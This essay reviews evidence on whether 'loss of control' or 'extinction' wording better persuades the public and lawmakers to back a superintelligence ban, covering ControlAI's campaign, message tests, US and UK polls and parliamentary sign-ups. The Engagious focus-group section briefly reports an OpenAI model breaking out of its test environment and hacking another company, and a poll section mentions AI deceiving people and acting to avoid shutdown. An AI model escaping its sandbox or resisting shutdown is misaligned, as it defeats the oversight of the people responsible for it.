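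He is right about that, although the sentence only reports other people's warning. More than 100 lawmakers signed, so the prediction that none would was wrong. But this doesn't show that "extinction" was the better choice, because ControlAI did not offer a similar group of lawmakers the same statement with "loss of control" in its place.

ControlAI also has a strategic reason for keeping the word. Miotti and colleagues expect countries to lose economic and military advantages under a ban, so governments will be tempted by half-measures. They believe governments will resist that temptation only if they understand that human survival depends on the ban. If they are right, "control" is too weak on its own, because a government that feared only loss of control might settle for closer monitoring and a better off-switch.

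They write that their communications "solely focus on extinction risk", and they criticise AI companies for using euphemisms. To measure success, they count public declarations by lawmakers they have briefed, but only those that explicitly mention extinction risk or preventing superintelligence, so a speech that merely called for AI to stay under human control would not count.

### Did control replace extinction?

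ControlAI mostly uses "control" alongside "extinction" rather than in place of it. It often describes its purpose in terms of control and puts extinction in the titles of what it publishes. On its podcast, ControlAI promises a future "where humanity remains in control", and one episode is called *Avoiding Extinction with Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy*. *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, Miotti's May 2026 article for *The Spectator*, opens with a technology that is accelerating beyond anyone's ability to control it, and his author's note describes ControlAI as working to keep humanity in control. A likely reason is that a motto needs a goal, and an organisation can work towards human control but can only try to prevent extinction.

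The Future of Life Institute has moved further from extinction wording. Its 2025 statement lists extinction last among its concerns, and the campaign page for Aguirre's essay, Keep The Future Human, warns that AI will replace people and urges readers to act "before we lose control of our future".

ControlAI's early years are harder to judge. One critic accused its leaders of deception and of "strategic conflation" of extinction risk with other issues. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Alfour posted, called the deepfake campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Miotti answered the conflation charge by listing times he and his colleagues had publicly warned of extinction, beginning in September 2023.

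The list has no entry between October 2023 and October 2024, a period that includes the whole deepfake campaign. It was offered only as a few examples, so the gap doesn't prove silence. But Alfour says that ControlAI began with short campaigns on several issues "to get things going funding-wise", and concentrated on superintelligence and extinction once it had raised the money. "Control" probably appealed partly because it was broad enough to cover all of those campaigns, though none of ControlAI's leaders says so in these accounts.

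Not everyone considers "loss of control" gentler than "extinction". *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, groups both among messages centred on catastrophe.

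## Does control wording persuade people better than extinction wording?

Nobody knows, because no published experiment up to early December 2026 appears to have warned some people about losing control of AI and others about extinction while keeping everything else the same. Researchers have mostly compared extinction warnings with warnings about nearer harms such as job loss, and the extinction warnings usually do badly. Anyone estimating how control wording would do instead has to guess from tests with other purposes.

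### Extinction against jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which warnings about AI would get the public to act. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

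In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. They saw each message about three times on average. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them rate every message highly.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

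Loss of control was not one of the six themes, so it has no score. Even if one of the three existential messages mentioned it, the theme's average would hide any effect it had. Extinction's last place is also only relative, because respondents had to mark one message in each round as the least compelling, even if any of the 18 would have persuaded them to sign a petition. The test shows that extinction messages were less compelling than jobs messages, not that they fail to persuade.

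Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction wording is weak. People push away reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers that have no connection to their lives. Only the first gives control wording an advantage, because a campaigner can warn of losing control without mentioning death. The other two should weaken both wordings, since a machine that escapes human direction is about as remote from most people's lives as one that kills everybody. If these explanations are right, control wording should persuade people somewhat better than extinction wording, but less well than warnings about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

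Extinction also came last in a British trial. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial from March 2026 by Social Change Lab, which researches social movements. The researchers had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index of the results, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index presumably gives 100 to the harm that moved people most, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. The post includes no score for loss of control. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which makes the trial better evidence about behaviour than a survey of opinions.

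Jobs ranked first by a wide margin in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. The American test didn't include the environment, so a theme's rank depends partly on which other themes are tested. That means nobody can work out where loss of control would have ranked in either test.

Both tests used written messages about many different harms. Extinction wording may work better for a speaker who has a whole evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 96% agreed afterwards that reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction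 or severe disempowerment, if development went on unimpeded, was 70%. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it.

Soares co-wrote the book, and people who attend a talk about it are not typical voters. No comparison audience heard a talk about losing control. But the result suggests that people reject talk of extinction less often when somebody has time to explain it, as ControlAI tries to do in its meetings with lawmakers.

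Another complaint about extinction wording is that it distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about existential risk worried more about catastrophe but no less about present harms. The risk of distraction is therefore a weak reason for campaigners to switch from extinction wording to control wording, at least when they address the public.

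### The nearest thing to a comparison

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes a small survey that Nathan Young and a co-author ran in 2024 for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Each respondent gave a probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave the probability again. One argument was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

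Two of the real arguments were about losing control. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* calls them "loss of control via speed" and "loss of control via inferiority". In the first, AI changes the world so quickly that people have less chance to influence events. In the second, AI systems are far more competent than the people who are supposed to be in charge.

The speed argument was among the three that raised people's estimates most, and the inferiority argument was in the group just below. The argument from expert opinion, which resembles the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, did worst. On the face of it, campaigners would do better to explain how people might lose control than to report that experts fear extinction.

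The numbers are too small to rely on. The main survey had 500 respondents, or about 45 for each argument. Two thirds of them didn't change their estimate of the risk, and the average rise was about 1.3%. Respondents rated the music argument among the most compelling, so their ratings mean very little. One reader noticed that the expert argument implied a risk of around 5%, which would give anyone with a higher starting estimate a reason to lower it.

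Everyone surveyed also answered a question about the same outcome, extinction or disempowerment. The survey therefore tested whether talking about loss of control makes extinction more believable, which is how García Martínez's briefings suggest using it. It did not test a campaign that talks about control without mentioning extinction.

An earlier round of the same survey included counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. This is a warning for campaigners, because in politics somebody nearly always supplies the counterargument.

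*What concerns people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how much each of 16 problems worried them. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" came seventh and superintelligence thirteenth. Respondents worried more about governments using AI for authoritarian control, which came third. The gap between seventh and thirteenth may be partly chance, because many neighbouring items had overlapping margins of error. Superintelligence was also not a stand-in for extinction, because its short definition mentioned only possible harm to humanity.

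About half the participants, chosen at random, also read longer descriptions with examples. The superintelligence description included a question about whether anyone could control such a system and a warning of "the end of all life on earth". Across all 16 problems, the longer texts raised average concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, too little to distinguish from chance. People who have already made up their minds about AI may not respond much to any wording.

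Some indirect evidence suggests that control wording might persuade more people than extinction wording. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans why they disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning of extinction (*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*). Of those who disagreed, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them accepted that it posed other risks. Another 8.8% said that AI would be under our control. A warning about control might win over some of the first group and would fail with the second. But Rethink Priorities didn't show anyone such a warning, which might have attracted objections of its own.

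Two other recent studies asked people about control, but neither shows whether control wording persuades better than extinction wording. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found more than 80% agreement with each of three statements about control, but it had no matching statements about extinction. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) measured people's worry about losing control after they had read about AI in different styles, so control was the outcome rather than the message being tested.

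### Frightening and hopeful articles

Researchers tested the tone of warnings before they tested which danger to describe. Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read nothing, a fearful article about AI risk, a hopeful one, or one that moved from fear to hope. All three articles said that AI could cause catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. Her experiment can't show whether control or extinction wording persuades people better, because every article covered both.

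The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of people who read no article. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the difference from the other two was not statistically significant. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset the effect of fear.

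If extinction wording is more frightening than control wording, Johanna's results suggest that it could win more support for a pause but seem less credible, so the better wording would depend on the campaign's goal. This is a guess, and Johanna asks readers to treat even her own findings with caution because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter also pointed out that she used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the articles could have caused the differences.

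### What the Hugging Face story changed

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious ran dial tests of scripts with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each line, then discussed what they had heard. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

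The scripts started with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, went on to catastrophic risks, and ended with regulations, including a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. In the first round, people supported the regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

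For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect and says participants no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering. The incident also reminded them of films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

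The Hugging Face story, about AI escaping control, made warnings of catastrophe more believable. This fits García Martínez's experience that lawmakers respond to concrete examples. The result offers less support for her habit of starting with a list of famous signatories, though British parliamentarians may trust such names more than American conservatives do. It doesn't show that control is a better slogan than extinction, because participants in both rounds heard about a range of catastrophic risks.

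Focus groups can't measure how much more persuasive one wording is than another. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it doesn't say how many took part. If each round had 40 people, a difference of less than about 22 percentage points between the rounds could plausibly be due to chance, even with random sampling. People in a group also influence one another, so their opinions aren't independent.

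The Hugging Face story was one of several changes to the script. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better, and added an open admission that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have made the audience friendlier to the rest of the script.

Focus groups are better at finding out what listeners understand and which lines irritate them. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) used them this way. It tested descriptions of AI in a first round of survey experiments, then used six discussion sessions with 36 people to refine the ones that had done well. Engagious could do the reverse and test its two scripts in a randomised survey.

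### Whose control do voters have in mind?

A volunteer who had canvassed New York voters for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate with an AI safety platform, reported in 2026 that the voters were surprisingly willing to talk about existential risk. About 90% of them stayed for the whole conversation. They accepted phrases such as "we could lose control over it" and the point that AI companies don't understand how their own systems work, although the volunteer had expected them to dismiss AI as a word predictor or a bubble.

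The volunteer avoided talking about extinction. They thought that expecting voters to worry about it more than unemployment would be asking too much, and that talk of everyone dying soon would only demotivate people. The volunteer therefore had no conversations about extinction to compare with the ones about control.

One reader replied that the voters probably took "loss of control" to mean the use of AI by large companies, governments and employers, which ordinary voters can't control. The reader thought that most hostility to AI concerns these uses, and that the idea of an AI taking over the world is too strange to occur to most people unless they are discussing a film. Another participant disagreed, saying that ordinary people mostly ask whether AI will take their jobs and whether it will take over the world.

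Both could be right about different voters, and there is other evidence for each. Trippenbach and colleagues held focus groups with people especially worried about AI at work, and say these people saw AI as part of a wider loss of control. The comments they quote are about capitalism and "tech bros" who want to make money. In Britain, a former teacher quoted in *UK Compass* said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

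*101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI* reports a different result from interviews with 101 people on doorsteps and in parks in New York and New Jersey. Almost all were worried about superhuman AI becoming too powerful for humans to control. That question said what would escape control and from whom, so people were unlikely to think of an employer. When asked about politicians who supported the vaguer "controls on developing more powerful AI", at least one person thought that the politicians would get control of the AIs.

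A campaigner who says only "keep AI under human control" may win agreement from people who want stronger unions or a different government. Such support suits the Pro-Human AI Declaration better than a campaign to ban superintelligence, because these people may be satisfied with something other than a ban.

Bores lost the Democratic primary (Frazier, Bores and Rozenshtein, 2026, *The Politics and Politicking of AI with Assemblymember Alex Bores*). His defeat is poor evidence about wording because interest groups spent millions of dollars on the race and voters had many other reasons for their choice.

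### What each test compared

| Test | Run or funded by | Sample | Outcome | Control against extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Seismic Foundation, Blue State, Centre for Future Generations | 1,063 Americans, October 2025 | Most and least compelling message | No, extinction against five other themes |
| Social Change Lab's trial | Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults, March 2026 | Willingness to act | No, extinction against other harms |
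| AI Impacts | AI Impacts | 500 Americans in the main survey, 2024 | Estimated chance of extinction or disempowerment | Indirectly, with two arguments about losing control |
| Travis M. | Clearer Thinking | 403 Americans, October 2025 | Level of concern | No, short descriptions against long ones |
| Johanna | Lightspeed Grants | 1,200 Americans, 2023 or later | Perceived risk, support for policies | No, both dangers in every article |
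| Kestin and Soares | The authors, from Harvard and MIRI | 89 people at an event, March 2026 | Estimated risk, priority | No, extinction only |
| Engagious | No sponsor named | Conservative and liberal men and women, July and August 2026 | Dial reactions and discussion | No, two scripts that both covered catastrophe |

### A test that could settle it

A decisive experiment would need to assign people at random to four groups. The first would read a neutral paragraph about AI. The second would read that companies are building AI that nobody may be able to control, and the third that companies are building AI that could kill everyone. The fourth would read both claims, with loss of control causing extinction, which is how ControlAI usually puts it.

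The texts should match in length, in the experts they cite and in how certain they sound. Otherwise the test might only show that people prefer "may" to "will". Each arm should also use several versions of its text to avoid the weakness in Johanna's experiment.

The researchers would then invite everyone to sign the same real petition for a ban on superintelligence. The petition couldn't use the Future of Life Institute's phrase "safely and controllably", because people who had just read about control would find it more familiar. The researchers should commit in advance to using the difference in signatures between the control arm and the extinction arm as the main result.

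The number of people needed in each arm, *n*, follows from a standard formula:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who sign in the two arms. Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If 50% signed in one arm and 55% in the other, *n* would be about 1,560 per arm, or about 6,240 people across four arms. If only about a quarter signed, as in Social Change Lab's trial, 1,250 per arm would be enough to tell 25% from 30%. A 90% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 55% would require about 2,090 per arm.

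By the same formula, the AI Impacts survey, with 45 people per argument, could reliably detect only differences of about 30 points or more. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes planned message experiments with eight conditions and about 1,600 participants. With 200 people in each condition, they could reliably detect differences of about 14 points or more. The proposal budgets $13,175 for recruitment, or roughly $8 a person. At that price, participants for the four-arm test would cost about $51,000, a tiny fraction of the Future of Life Institute's advertising budget for its declaration.

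After the petition, the researchers should ask people who saw the control wording an open question about who they thought might lose control, and to whom. If that wording drew more signatures, but mostly from people who were thinking of their employers, it would be attracting supporters for a different cause. The researchers should also show everyone a rebuttal and measure support again a week later, because the AI Impacts survey suggests that counterarguments can reverse a small gain.

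None of this would show ControlAI what to say to lawmakers, and there are too few lawmakers for a similar trial. If ControlAI briefed half of the 650 members of the House of Commons with one wording and half with the other, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 11 percentage points or more.

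## How much public support do the polls show?

About eight in ten Americans want their government to keep AI under human control, and even larger shares of people in Britain and the United States support safety requirements for the companies that build it. Support for stopping development is much less certain, ranging from 30% to 68% in American polls. It is lowest when pollsters also offer the choice of slowing down.

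### The view in 2023

Americans were uneasy about AI before the campaigns began. According to AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, 55% told Monmouth University in early 2023 that AI could eventually pose an existential threat, up from 44% in 2015. The same share wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

Rethink Priorities found later that year that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Of those who disagreed, 8.8% expected AI to stay under human control, so they made up less than 4% of all Americans.

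However, agreement with a poll statement can be shallow, because people often agree with whatever a pollster says, especially if they have rarely thought about the subject. AI Impacts also lists a 2017 Morning Consult survey in which 50% of 2,200 people agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. It is unlikely that half of Americans had compared AI with nuclear war and decided that AI was worse.

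### The Future of Life Institute's 64%

The Future of Life Institute commissioned Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It published the results three days before it launched the Statement on Superintelligence. The institute reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built, and 5% supported the status quo.

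Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) splits the 64% into 30% who said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who would allow it only after somebody confirms that it can be controlled and made safe. Another 16% were content for development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The 5% in the institute's headline is presumably part of this group, so about three times as many people were willing to continue development as the headline suggests.

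Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many researchers thought such systems could follow within months or even weeks of expert-level AI, which may have alarmed some of them. But they read too that supporters expected enormous benefits, and they rated six benefits as well as six risks. They found both sides persuasive: 67% said solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66% said AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to. Someone who accepts both reasons will naturally choose to wait for proof, because waiting seems to offer the benefits without the danger.

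"Potential extinction of humanity" scored 66%, the same as loss of control. People who knew most about AI's abilities chose extinction slightly more often (79% against 77%), while those who knew least chose loss of control more often (52% against 48%). These gaps are too small to guide a campaigner's choice of words. The other four risks scored between 61% and 65%, which suggests that people who dislike the idea of superhuman AI will accept almost any reason for not building it.

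### How "until" doubles the support

In Bryson Gillette's poll, 30% of respondents would never build superhuman AI, and 34% would build it once somebody had confirmed that it was controllable and safe. Another 16% would carry on with development, 16% were somewhere in between, and 4% didn't know.

If a pollster asks these people whether they support a permanent ban, only the first 30 have a clear reason to say yes. If the pollster asks about a ban *until* superintelligence is proven safe and controllable, the 34 can say yes too, and support more than doubles to 64 without anyone changing their mind. A few of the first 30 might refuse because they think the condition is too weak, but most would probably prefer a conditional ban to none.

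A poll question about a "ban" with no stated duration would probably get between 30 and 64 percent support, because the 34 percent whose answer depends on whether the ban could end would have to guess.

The same answers could also support a headline the institute would not welcome, that at least half of respondents would accept superhuman AI on some terms. That counts the 34% who would build it after confirmation and the 16% who would carry on. The 64% is a majority for waiting, but it includes both people who would eventually build superhuman AI and people who never would.

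The result doesn't quite show majority support for the Statement on Superintelligence either, because the statement also requires broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in, and the answer respondents chose mentioned neither. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) uses the phrase "proven safe and controllable". This is stricter than "confirming", since a company could confirm something with a test that falls well short of proof.

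In late September 2026 Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence again, this time defining it as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it. That result falls between 30% and 64%, as expected from the arithmetic, but the mention of companies makes it harder to interpret. A voter who distrusts technology firms but would be happy for a public laboratory to build superintelligence could also have answered "opposed".

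### Stopping or slowing down

In the 2025 poll, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents rated each approach separately, and because the two shares add up to well over 100%, more than a third must have supported both.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked people to choose among four options for what American AI companies should do. Only 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose to slow down. Support for stopping was lower than in the institute's poll a year earlier, although a summer of warnings about rogue AI agents should have made it more popular. The most likely reason is that people who want caution could choose a milder form of it,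 though the polls' wording differs in other ways too.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, also concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. PauseAI can fairly say that most Americans share its worry about the pace, but it can't assume that they prefer its remedy.

*68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports higher support for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Some of that support may come from people who care about only one of the two measures.

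### Does it matter who pays for the poll?

In a YouGov poll of the British public commissioned by ControlAI, 87% wanted AI developers to prove that their systems were safe before release, and 79% wanted an AI regulator. The AI Policy Institute, which also favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

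Quinnipiac, which has no campaign to promote, got almost the same figure, which suggests that the sponsors didn't get these answers by slanting their questions. It asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes. Support also seems to hold when a question mentions competition with China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

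Safety rules are popular regardless of who sponsors the poll. Sponsors have more influence through the questions they choose and what they claim the answers support. In ControlAI's poll, 87% backed proof of safety before *release*, which is closer to the British campaign statement than to a ban on development. A fairer test of support for a ban would mention its drawbacks, such as a delay to new medicines or the need for inspectors in foreign data centres. Quinnipiac and Fox each mentioned a drawback, but only when asking about milder measures.

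### After the summer of 2026

The best recent evidence on control is an Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 adults, drawn at random from a panel designed to represent the whole country. The poll ran from 24 to 28 September 2026 and has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers.

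It is hard to say what the other two in ten want, because almost nobody campaigns for AI to escape human control. Some may doubt the danger, and others may not want the government involved. The question also doesn't specify who should control AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, is most afraid that self-driving trucks will take his job. He also mentions the film *Terminator* and says of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

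Quinnipiac's respondents had a similar mixture of fears, with 52% more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% more worried about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. For the larger group, an AI that obeys its owner perfectly may be the problem. Three-quarters of all respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust probably explains some of the support for restrictions, since Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found in a national survey from 2023 that people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions.

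Fear of extinction was also common. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival, although only 38% were very concerned. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could do so, apparently citing the same Politico poll as Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). The rise from Monmouth's 55% to Quinnipiac's 73% may be real, but the words "concerned" and "potentially" make Quinnipiac's question easier to agree with.

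Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared on 22 September, in the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Other poll results barely changed. YouGov (2026) found at the start of June that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a mid-September poll in which half of voters thought the same. In Quinnipiac's polling, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

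The two parties may be moving apart, however. In YouGov's June poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points instead of five (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Some of the difference could come from how the two pollsters choose respondents and define party supporters. But Donald Trump spoke against slowing down between the two polls, and Republicans may have followed him. If so, the parties' agreement on human control could also weaken once a politician ties it to a particular law.

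| What people supported | Pollster | When | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | US adults | 30% |
| Never developing superhuman AI | Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | 30% |
| Opposition to companies building superintelligence | Bryson Gillette, reported by Mousicos | September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | 58% |
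| Superhuman AI never, or only after confirming control and safety | Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | 64% |
| Human control as a very or extremely important government aim | AP-NORC, reported by Ortutay and Sanders | September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | About 80% |
| A guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | 86% |
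| Independent safety standards, even at the cost of speed | Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | US adults | 86% |

### How much do respondents know?

Bryson Gillette tested its 2025 respondents on 16 things that AI could or could not yet do. Only 24% got 12 or more right, and 15% got 7 or fewer. Fewer than half knew that AI could deceive people, and fewer still knew that it could act to avoid being shut down.

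Among people who scored highest on the AI knowledge test, 77% considered loss of control a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 52% of the lowest scorers. This may not mean that support will grow as people learn more, because the test is partly circular. Believing that AI deceives people and resists shutdown raised a person's score, and anyone who believes those things has more reason to be afraid. People who described themselves as advanced or expert were much keener on AI, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of the lowest scorers.

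People who know little about AI also rely more on the information a questionnaire gives them. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that respondents to another national survey gave median forecasts of two years for artificial general intelligence and five for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Many evidently thought artificial general intelligence would arrive before human-level AI and be less capable, whereas campaigners often treat the two as roughly the same. A poll on banning any of these systems will therefore partly measure reactions to the definition it provides.

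### Would anyone vote on it?

Support is the share of people who favour a policy, and salience is how much they care about it compared with other issues. Salience matters more in an election because most voters support many policies that never affect their vote.

Before telling a politician that a ban wins elections, campaigners would need to know how many voters on each side would switch their vote over it. In a constituency of 100,000 voters who divide like Bryson Gillette's respondents, a candidate who promises a conditional ban pleases 64,000 of them and displeases the 16,000 who want to carry on. The switching rates in this example are invented. If 2% of the first group would switch, the candidate gains 1,280 votes. If 10% of the second group would switch, perhaps because they work in technology, the candidate loses 1,600, for a net loss of 320.

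The polls on superintelligence give only hints about whether concern would affect votes. AP-NORC asked people to rate the importance of several aims for AI policy, so a person could rate human control as extremely important and still choose a candidate because of food prices. People rated protecting workers about as highly as human control, and most adults also rated the environment and economic growth as highly important. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, only about half of Americans had thought about AI's long-term effects with any frequency. The lowest scorers on the poll's test had thought about them least, yet 70% of them were still concerned. Concern that appears mainly when a pollster asks about it is unlikely to decide many votes.

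Voters would also find it difficult to express the worry through their votes. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Even among committed supporters, only about half thought their own party was better on AI. Many may also think superhuman AI is inevitable, since 67% of Bryson Gillette's respondents expected somebody to develop it and only 23% expected anything to prevent it.

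A few days before the November 2026 midterms, Mousicos suggested that fears about AI could influence who controlled Congress. That was possible, but Bryson Gillette's finding that 58% oppose superintelligence doesn't show it, because the figure doesn't measure what those voters would give up to stop it. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had a more visible part in the campaign. A data centre has neighbours, and a candidate can promise to block it. To find out whether superintelligence affects votes in the same way, a pollster could describe pairs of candidates whose positions on AI, taxes and health care vary at random, and see which differences change people's choices.

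## How did British parliamentarians and ministers respond?

ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British lawmakers to support its campaign. By 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was saying that humans must always retain control over AI, but his government had refused to support ControlAI's bill, and it was still legal to try to build a superintelligence in Britain.

### 125 names

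By 5 May 2026, ControlAI counted 125 supporters of its campaign statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in devolved legislatures. About half of the Westminster supporters were peers, so roughly 46 of the 650 MPs supported it. In its account of its British work, ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and the MPs Anneliese Dodds and Sir John Whittingdale among its supporters.

The totals appear in a favourable assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded and which collaborates with ControlAI. They got their data on the campaign from ControlAI and let it comment on a draft, and they recommend giving it more money. They disclose all of this and invite criticism.

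They report that about 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support it went on to sign. This count is fairly strict because it excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began. Dividing the 125 supporters by the roughly 160 meetings would have given 78%.

The stricter rate also suggests that many supporters did not need a briefing. If each of 160 meetings was with a different politician who had not yet signed, a rate of 48.5% would account for about 78 supporters. The other 47 or so, more than a third of the total, must then have joined in another way. The assessment attributes only five to ten supporters to emails from ControlAI's British subscribers, so most of the rest probably signed when ControlAI's staff first wrote to them or at the start of a meeting.

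### Was that fast?

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest. The monthly averages below follow from its figures.

| Campaign | Who signed up | Time taken | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 3.7 |
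| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 7.3 |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 signatories | About 3 years | 1.4 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge | 1,152 councillors | About 2 months | 576 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Not comparable |
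| Results UK, against poverty | More than 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 0.8 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

ControlAI looks less exceptional when only MPs are counted. It recruited about three MPs a month, the same as Zero Hour, whose supporters include 192 MPs. The People's Pledge recruited more than twice as many a month, and the Big Ask more than three times as many. Monthly averages also make longer-running campaigns look slower, since any campaign signs up its most willing supporters first.

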